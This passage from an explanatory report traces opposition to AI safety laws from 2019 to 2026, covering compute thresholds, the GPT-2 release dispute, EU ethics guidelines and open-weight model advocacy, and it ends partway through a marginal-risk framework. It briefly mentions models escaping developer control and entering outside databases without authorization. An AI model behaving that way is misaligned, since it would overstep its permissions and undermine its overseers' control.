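# Organized Opposition to AI Safety Regulation, 2019 to 2026

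## What AI safety regulation asks for and who opposes it

Since about 2019, people and organizations with little else in common have opposed laws meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They include programmers who publish AI models for anyone to use, free-market think tanks, large technology companies and their investors, civil-liberties lawyers and scholars of AI ethics. The laws they oppose, called safety-motivated regulation here, address catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system. The term excludes rules on bias, privacy and copyright, which many of the opponents favour.

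The main examples of AI safety regulation are the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, and three American state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act date from late 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 dates from July 2026. The United States has no federal equivalent.

### What the laws require

The duties fall almost entirely on the companies that build AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and lists four duties common to all of them: writing a safety plan, assessing what dangerous things a model can do, taking measures against the dangers found, and publishing the plan, often with redactions.

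SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere does not count. That exclusion reflects the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools allow.

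A large developer's plan must explain how it will recognize and respond to dangerous capabilities, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

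Illinois and the EU are stricter than California on some points. In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, publish a redacted version of the audit, and report incidents within 72 hours, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, written by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) for clients of the law firm Skadden. Illinois penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's penalties stop at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full duties. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

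Supporters have often wanted more. Some proposals would make developers liable for the harm itself, so that a state or a victim could sue. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, in 2024, state legislators moved from liability toward transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. Other proposals would require a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a regime in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky models. Neither the AI Act nor any of the three state laws goes that far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to tell how the new transparency rules will affect companies' practices or actual harm.

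### Why the laws single out frontier models

Legislators cannot name dangerous models in advance because the models do not exist yet, so they need a sign of danger that developers can measure before release. Most have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, compares measuring it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Models above the threshold, or near the leading edge generally, are called frontier models.

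*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Compute correlates with capability, developers know it before deployment, outsiders can in principle check it, and it rises with cost, so the burden falls on the richest firms. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model, its term for a model that can do many tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The American state laws use 10^26. Neither number marks a known point of danger. The European one was reportedly a compromise between factions that wanted 10^24 and 10^26 (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024).

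The arithmetic is simple. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of peak for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

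100,000 × 2,600,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 10^26

A company with 100,000 such chips would reach the American threshold in about a month and the European one in three days. A company with 1,000 chips would need more than eight years to reach the American threshold, which is why supporters say it spares small firms.

For many language models, multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six, gives an estimate of the operations used in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.8 × 10^25. That is above the European threshold and below the American one. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it.

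Outsiders often have to guess how much compute was used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, under the American threshold, while CSIS counted the same model as over it. Epoch identified 33 models above 10^25 in its mid-2025 list. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more models, including many no longer at the frontier.

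Compute has also become a weaker guide to capability. The early rules were designed around pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes the growing importance of reinforcement learning, a later phase of training by trial and reward, and of the computing power a model uses while answering. SB 53 partly allows for this by counting reinforcement learning and other later training toward the total, but not the computing power used to answer. It also applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year. The EU's AI Office can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that Newsom commissioned after the veto, acknowledges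 that thresholds are "imperfect" because they set a fixed cutoff for risks that mostly vary continuously.

### The supporters' case

Supporters of these laws argue that lawsuits are not enough. A court can make a company pay for a faulty product, but no payment reverses an epidemic, and damage on that scale could exceed everything the company owns. Other people would then bear part of the loss, while the profit from releasing early goes to the developer. Competition makes this worse, since a firm that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that does not. The leading companies have promised to test anyway, but they can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, while a law binds both them and their rivals.

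Some of the support for AI safety regulation comes from inside the industry. In June 2024, current and former AI company employees wrote in an open letter that the companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a line quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047. CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The Future of Life Institute, which produced the index, campaigns for regulation, so its grades are not neutral, but readers can check the count against what the firms have published. Brookings, another Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the state can enforce.

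*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which a law passed too early may entrench rules that do not work and one passed too late may leave people exposed. It recommends starting with laws that produce evidence, such as incident reporting requirements. It adds that some risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without authorization. Many opponents dispute that such incidents foreshadow mass casualties.

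Supporters of regulation are also organized. A California Legislature analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53. CSIS found that many of the same civil-society organizations worked on both the state bills and the EU's code of practice, and that some of them share philanthropic funders. Opponents often point out that much of the money for AI safety work comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to decide how to do the most good.

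### The events of 2023

Until 2023 this was mostly an argument among researchers, who had disagreed about the danger of publishing AI models since OpenAI held back its GPT-2 text generator in 2019. The public took an interest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, signed the letter, but no major laboratory paused.

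On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

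President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training runs and share their safety-test results. It did not require developers to get a licence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but according to CSIS its threshold remains the reference point for most state bills. On 1 and 2 November 2023, ministers and company leaders met at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

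Opposition grew over the same months. Nine days after the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, known for an early critique of large language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary futures and neglected the harm AI companies were already doing. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in an essay that AI would save the world, and that some who called for regulation stood to profit from it. Altman's licensing proposal was open to that suspicion, since a licence can shut out newcomers. Such critics warn of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are meant to govern. On the eve of the Bletchley summit Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement defending open AI development.

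### Who the opponents are

- Open-source developers, and companies that release model weights, argue that nobody can recall a model or police its users after others have downloaded it. Duties that suit a company running its own chatbot could therefore make publication impossible.
- Free-market institutes doubt that regulators can foresee which uses will prove harmful, and prefer to apply existing law when harm occurs. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022, goes further and holds that technology, AI above all, should advance as fast as possible.
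- Technology companies, investors and trade associations such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress object to compliance costs, to liability for what customers do with a model, and to rules that differ from state to state.
- Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation worry about government power over speech, software and research.
- Some AI-ethics scholars think that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions, and makes the companies' products look more powerful than they are.

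The opponents are not one movement, and some of them would be unlikely partners. Gebru and Bender's reply to the pause letter called for regulation that would make the companies building these systems transparent and accountable, which many accelerationists would reject outright. Chun and colleagues record lobbying during the AI Act negotiations by large American technology companies, by President Macron on behalf of the French developer Mistral, and by LAION, a German nonprofit that promotes open AI research.

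An organization can oppose one AI safety law and support another. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic published its own model for transparency legislation in 2025. OpenAI asked for licences in 2023, and in 2026 it proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, so the states could no longer add anything stricter.

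## The first disputes, 2019 to 2021

In 2019 no legislature was considering a bill on frontier models. Most of the arguments that opponents later used against such bills were already circulating in disputes over whether a laboratory should publish a text generator, what a set of voluntary European guidelines should rule out, and how readily American agencies should regulate AI.

### GPT-2 and the argument over release

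OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a few opening lines for a page or more. In the best-known sample, OpenAI wrote two sentences about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a news story with a scientist it had made up, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the training code, the data and the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, about 12 times as many as the small version.

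OpenAI explained why it was withholding the full GPT-2 model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first so that the field had time to discuss the implications. It also asked governments to track the capabilities of AI systems, a much milder request than the licensing Altman proposed in 2023.

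Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, according to a review of the year from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. In a Twitter post collected by the programming site Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI's policy director that the company was doing the "opposite of open".

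The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected to how OpenAI withheld the model, but took no position on whether it should have. Journalists had tried the full model before outside researchers could, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. EFF wrote that the public needed education about what AI could do, "not existential fear-mongering about vague threats". It also criticized OpenAI for supporting its warning with a bullet-point list instead of a risk assessment. Only a few rich laboratories could afford to train such models, and EFF worried that if they stopped publishing, research would turn into an arms race between large companies.

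EFF's most technical objection was to OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. Nobody can repair society's weakness for convincing fake text the way a company repairs software, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult more widely before making such decisions.

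Two essays in *The Gradient*, an online AI magazine, then debated whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), by the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang, distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Zhang argued that governments have to restrict destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb protects nobody from it, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know it exists. Stalin could erase executed rivals from photographs because few people then realized that photographs could be altered, whereas thirty years of Photoshop have done little damage because everybody knows they can be. Zhang considered GPT-2 a deceptive technology and doubted that it was good enough to fool many people, since the unicorns in OpenAI's sample had one horn in the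 first sentence and four in the second. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

Eric Zelikman, also at Stanford, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that text is a harder case than pictures, because people use language for almost all communication. Zelikman worried most about short comments posted in bulk to make an opinion look popular, since short comments need little coherence. Readers had spotted fake public comments on US net-neutrality rules by their near-identical wording, but a model like GPT-2 could easily vary the wording. People could adapt, but Zelikman saw a drawback to each way of doing so. Verifying every user would end anonymity online, trusting only people one knows would reinforce echo chambers, and writing at greater length would help only until the models improved.

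Both writers expected others to reproduce the model before long. Zelikman conceded that large companies and governments, the most likely abusers, could build their own, and saw this as a reason for legislation: "Proactive laws are a must". He also thought it useful to practise restraint on a model that could do only limited damage, before a more dangerous one arrived. Zhang feared that such restraint would end a culture of openness to which the field owed its rapid progress. They disagreed less about the most dangerous technologies than their titles suggest. By Zhang's own test, a model that helped someone make a virus should be restricted, and SB 53 and similar laws later addressed harm of that kind.

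In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) tried to quantify what withholding the model achieved. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai and later a prominent defender of open models, estimated from GPT-2's size that a copy would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps double that with trial and error. He argued that a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, while many of the small organizations that might build defences could not. But he also thought a couple of months' warning was worth having, and he wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

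### The copies

In May 2019 OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights and announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions in turn after watching how people used the smaller ones. Meanwhile, it would share the largest with selected partners under contract. By then other groups were building their own versions. Toby Shevlane reconstructed what they did and why in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

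A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI went first, in late May, with Grover, a model built to write fake news, and a companion built to detect it. People rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team did not post the largest version online but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Lead author Rowan Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was in not releasing such models, because nobody could then study them and prepare defences.

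In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had built a copy of the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using free computing from Google that he valued at $43,000, and he assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him to explain the risk of disinformation but did not convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep superintelligent systems safe, then conceded that publishing this particular model would do little harm. But he argued that laboratories should be able to hold back a model they were unsure about without others rushing to undercut them, because one day the model might be dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and did not publish his copy, which turned out to be considerably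 worse than the original.

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, posted a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, two days after OpenAI had released a version half that size. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated that the computing, again supplied by Google, cost about $50,000. They argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could do this, many other people could too, and defenders might as well have the model. Salesforce, a large software company, released a slightly bigger model in September and argued that self-imposed moratoriums could not govern misuse.

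Shevlane found two reasons why the copies appeared so quickly. The Washington and Brown groups wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get adequate access, so they built their own versions. Google, according to Gokaslan, wanted to show that large models trained most easily on its own chips. Firms that sell the computing behind open models have therefore had a commercial interest in them since the dispute began.

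Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which publishes open models as a matter of principle, trained a copy and withheld the largest version. The Israeli company AI21 thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger of fake news but respected its schedule. NVIDIA published code for an even larger model without the weights, and an OpenAI employee told Shevlane that it did so to avoid bad press. Restraint held best in firms with lawyers and press officers. But it needed nearly everyone capable of building the model to take part, and two students could defeat it. Supporters of regulation can conclude from this that voluntary restraint fails without a law behind it, while open-source developers can conclude that restraint fails even with one.

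OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It said it had kept to its schedule to give others an example of a complete staged release, though one of its staff told Shevlane that the copies had also influenced the decision. In a study by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size, so the last step added little. Other partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadism. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this was weak evidence of safety, because its detector missed about one in twenty of the model's texts and it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Still, a comparable model had been freely available for more than two months with no known disaster.

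Five years later, Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, judged that OpenAI had foreseen the right misuses but got their timing wrong, since they came mostly with much better systems. The most disruptive use, low-grade text produced to earn money online, was not on OpenAI's list. Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that the slow release had led to more copies than an ordinary one would have, because people set out to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimated that the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen from $100,000 to about $500, and wrote that nobody can control a technology that becomes a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. That holds for any fixed level of ability, but frontier systems have remained expensive to train.

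The episode left Clark wary of licences and new regulatory agencies, because governments seldom give up power once they have it. He still favoured the monitoring OpenAI had asked for in 2019. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, went further and proposed that a neutral third party choose who gets early access to a new model, with a "staged release board" or federal auditors as a backstop.

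Staged release did not catch on. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, companies preferred to test a model, add safeguards and then launch it, until Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in 2026. Unlike OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, that model had already found thousands of serious flaws in working software, including some in every major operating system.

### Europe's expert group

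While OpenAI was deciding what to publish, the European Commission, the EU's executive, was preparing to legislate. In June 2018 it had appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise it, and on 8 April 2019 it published the group's ethics guidelines. Under these voluntary guidelines, AI systems should respect human autonomy, prevent harm, be fair and be explainable.

Chris Klöver and Alexander Fanta interviewed members of the group for *No red lines*. They counted 23 members from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM. Including lobbying associations brought the total to 26, half the group. Four members were specialists in ethics, and ten came from organizations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

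Two changes to the text caused most of the bitterness, and different people pressed for each. The group had asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Metzinger, many industry representatives pushed to remove the term "red lines". Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC named one of them, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, a trade association of 65 large companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. DigitalEurope declined to comment. The final guidelines omit the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" and refer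 to "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh.

The other change concerned a passage in which Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become independent of human control, or conscious. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but worth mentioning. Klöver and Fanta reported that the resistance this time came from academics, with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatening to leave the group if the passage stayed. It was reduced to a footnote recording that some members thought superintelligence and artificial consciousness could be long-term risks and that "many others consider this unrealistic". In a 2019 blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked on text with Metzinger, confirmed that their material did not survive, but not who removed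 it.

Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", by which he meant that companies hold a long ethical debate in order to postpone or prevent law. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts his newspaper article, in which he described the guidelines as "a compromise of which I am not proud", yet the best in the world on the subject. Some evidence supports the charge. Half the members had an interest in mild rules, the red lines disappeared, and the group had suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 in order to finish the guidelines. But the account of who pressed for what comes largely from Metzinger and Pachl, who lost the argument, and the guidelines did not prevent a law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it included versions of two of the red lines, on social scoring and facial recognition, as legal restrictions.

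### Washington chooses a light touch

On 11 February 2019, three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed federal agencies to make AI research a budget priority, open government data and computing to researchers, and reduce barriers to the use of AI. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, to advise agencies on how to regulate AI in the private sector.

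The office published a draft in January 2020 and the final memorandum that November. It told agencies to consider first whether a new rule was needed, and to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, including accidents and errors. They did not have to guard against every foreseeable risk. The office warned them against a precautionary approach that set the standard for AI so high that the public would lose AI's benefits and the country would lose its lead. This is close to permissionless innovation, the free-market doctrine that people should be free to try new technology unless someone can show serious harm. The memorandum still allowed narrow rules aimed at specific, demonstrated risks, and it listed fairness, transparency and safety among its principles.

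The guidance also touched on two questions that later became central. The office suggested that agencies could use their existing powers against burdensome and inconsistent state laws that stood in the way of a national market, an early form of the argument for preemption. It also limited the guidance to "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks, and set aside general AI at or above human level as speculative. The first American policy on regulating AI therefore did not cover the systems that safety advocates feared most. Its practical effect seems to have been small, since most agencies never published the regulatory plans it requested.

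### EleutherAI

OpenAI announced GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in 2020 and, unlike with GPT-2, published none of its weights. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received text back, so the company could charge them, watch how they used the model, and cut off anyone who abused it. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, which put copying it far beyond a student with borrowed chips.

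In July 2020 Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 a year earlier, started a group on Discord with Leo Gao and Sid Black to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. They called it EleutherAI, from the Greek word for free. Leahy saw no contradiction, arguing that GPT-3 had already shown every large company what was possible, so a public version would speed up few dangerous actors. He also argued that researchers outside the big laboratories, including those working on safety, needed a model whose internals they could examine. His first point was an argument from marginal risk, though few people yet used the term for AI models. It does not settle what to do about a model that has no existing equivalent.

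The volunteers published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, at the end of 2020. In 2021 they released two families of models, the larger with 6 billion weights. They also trained these on chips that Google lent them. The models were much less capable than GPT-3, but anyone could download them, and they gave open-source developers a working alternative to defend when legislators began to discuss restrictions. Leahy later came to support restrictions and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

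By the end of 2021, some of these arguments had organizations behind them. DigitalEurope and similar associations represented technology companies and had staff in the capitals where legislators would write the rules. Civil libertarians had EFF, founded in 1990, and opponents of precaution had free-market institutes that had made the same argument about earlier technologies. EleutherAI advocated open models, but it was a group of volunteers on a chat server, with no lobbyists and no legal status until 2023. The scholars who disliked talk of superintelligence had acted as individuals in Brussels. Gebru founded a research institute only in December 2021, a year after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. The accelerationists did not yet have a name, and the investors who would later finance election campaigns over AI had not yet formed a political committee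 to do so.

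## Open-source developers: the case for releasing models freely

By the end of 2023, people who publish AI models, including EleutherAI's volunteers, had allies at Meta, IBM, Mozilla and several leading universities, because governments had begun to discuss duties that these developers thought they could not meet. Most of the models they defend are open-weight rather than strictly open-source, which would also require the code, information about the training data and a free licence. The best-known releases seldom include all of these.

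### The argument for release

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, had been undecided about GPT-2 but had made up his mind by July 2023. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) replied to "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper that proposed safety standards, and perhaps licences, for developers of the most capable models. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

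Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it. A government that insists on a guarantee can get one only by keeping the model itself from the public and letting people use it through a narrow service such as ChatGPT, while the company's staff can still study the full model, retrain it and use it for any purpose. Howard argues that such rules will do little damage if AI proves to be an ordinary technology. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, they will have reserved it for a few companies, for governments and for anyone who can steal the model's weights through bribery or blackmail. He called this the "dislightenment" because it would reverse the Enlightenment's bet that a society is safer when it spreads education and the vote than when it trusts an elite. Six weeks earlier, *Is Avoiding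 Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had similarly argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

Much then depends on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Howard thinks it does, because most people want to create and protect, and experts in security and biology could study threats with the full power of the models. This argument is fairly persuasive for software, where one person's repair can reach millions of users in days, but weaker for an epidemic, since a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Howard would guard the physical bottlenecks instead, such as machines that print DNA, and admits that this would be a big job, though smaller than policing the world's computers. His slogan was "Regulate usage, not development", and he would hold people liable for what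 they do with a model and make them disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Other arguments for release are narrower and easier to check. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main ones and their limits.

The first argument is that outsiders who have the weights can test a developer's claims. With earlier technologies, the people harmed often noticed faults that the makers had missed. Safety testers can also attack an open model with the same tools a real attacker would use, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But somebody still has to do this work, and the weights reveal little about the data or labour that went into the model.

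Scientists have more practical objections to closed models. Companies regularly retire them, and nobody can then repeat the experiments that used them. The models' safety filters can also block legitimate work, such as a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. Researchers need the weights to examine a model's internals, as Leahy argued when EleutherAI began. For some questions, such as how bias passes from data into a model, they need the training data too, which most developers of open-weight models do not publish.

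The argument about power is a milder form of Howard's. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will discuss, whereas anyone can adapt an open model to another language, profession or set of values. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, which people who built on the released models did not have to pay. But they doubted that open models would reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing.

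### Duties that assume control

Many proposed safety duties are designed for developers that run their models on their own servers. These developers can read what users type, ban those who abuse the model, fix a flaw for everyone at once and, in an emergency, switch the model off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it on their own machines, where the developer has none of these controls. The developer can take down the download page, but people who already have the weights can keep and share them. In late 2023 Mistral distributed one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control.

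Developers cannot shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded. A legal duty to be able to shut a model down is therefore impossible to meet for published weights, unless the law covers only the copies a developer still controls. Monitoring and incident reporting raise the same difficulty, since the developer learns only of incidents that somebody reports to it. Users get fixes only if they choose to install them. A requirement to label AI-generated text or images also fails, because users can remove the labelling the developer built in.

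Derivatives, the modified versions that other people make, are harder still. The Chinese technology company Alibaba has published more than 460 models in its Qwen family, and others have built more than 300,000 on top of them (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). No company could inspect them all. Open-source developers argue that whoever modifies a model should answer for the result, just as someone who misuses a computer answers for the misuse. The rules on shutdown and derivatives in California's SB 1047 provoked this argument, while the EU's AI Act partly exempts open models from its duties.

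The objection does not apply to every safety law. A developer can assess a model, write a safety plan and protect the weights before release, and SB 53 consists largely of duties like these. A legislator could also conclude that if developers lose all control of a model once they release it, the law should require more of them beforehand. Tse and colleagues, whose organizations include a publisher of frontier open-weight models, similarly recommend that developers set stricter triggers for concern when they intend to release the weights.

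### From essays to organizations

The first large show of support was the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla published on the eve of the Bletchley summit. The statement acknowledged that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. It called the belief that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power, and asked for investment in open research and lower barriers for new companies. It also acknowledged that its signatories disagreed about how developers should release open models.

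1,821 people signed. About twenty of the 82 people at the top of the list were at universities and research institutes, including Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Aaron Gokaslan, who had recreated GPT-2 as a student. Stella Biderman signed for EleutherAI, and others came from Creative Commons and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Another eight worked for four companies with a direct stake in open models: Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The list does not support the charge that the open-model cause was simply a company campaign, though companies were involved from the start.

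The two most famous computer scientists on the list also had business interests. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but unlike them he dismissed the fear that AI would wipe out humanity. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, ran AI Fund, which builds start-ups. He had once compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Their standing made it harder to describe fear of catastrophe as the settled view of the field. Their interests do not make them wrong, and both had held these opinions for years.

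A month later, on 5 December 2023, IBM and Meta announced their own organization, the AI Alliance, with more than 50 other members. *Champion for Openness*, an article from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, put the number of founders at 57. They included Hugging Face, Howard's fast.ai, NASA and many universities. Most of the Alliance's plans were technical: safety benchmarks, open models in many languages, software for AI chips, and training. It also planned to inform policymakers about "precision regulation", meaning narrow rules for particular uses.

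Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the companies absent from the alliance. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to closed models. Several of the alliance's founders stood to gain if models were free: AMD and Intel sell chips that compete with Nvidia's, Dell sells servers, and Hugging Face runs the main website from which people download open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue.

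Academics and volunteers have a different interest in open release. They cannot afford to train large models, and much of their research would stop without access to other people's weights. They do work with the companies, and Kapoor and colleagues' paper has 25 co-authors, including academics and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. The paper still reports that open image models had already caused serious harm, a finding that does not suit the companies.

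### The marginal-risk framework

Early arguments about misuse often went past each other. One side showed that an open model could give accurate information about a dangerous virus, and the other replied that the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed comparing the danger with what people could already do, using closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps, which they illustrated with the use of AI to find exploitable flaws in software:

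1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here hackers, small criminal groups or governments use a model to search software for flaws.
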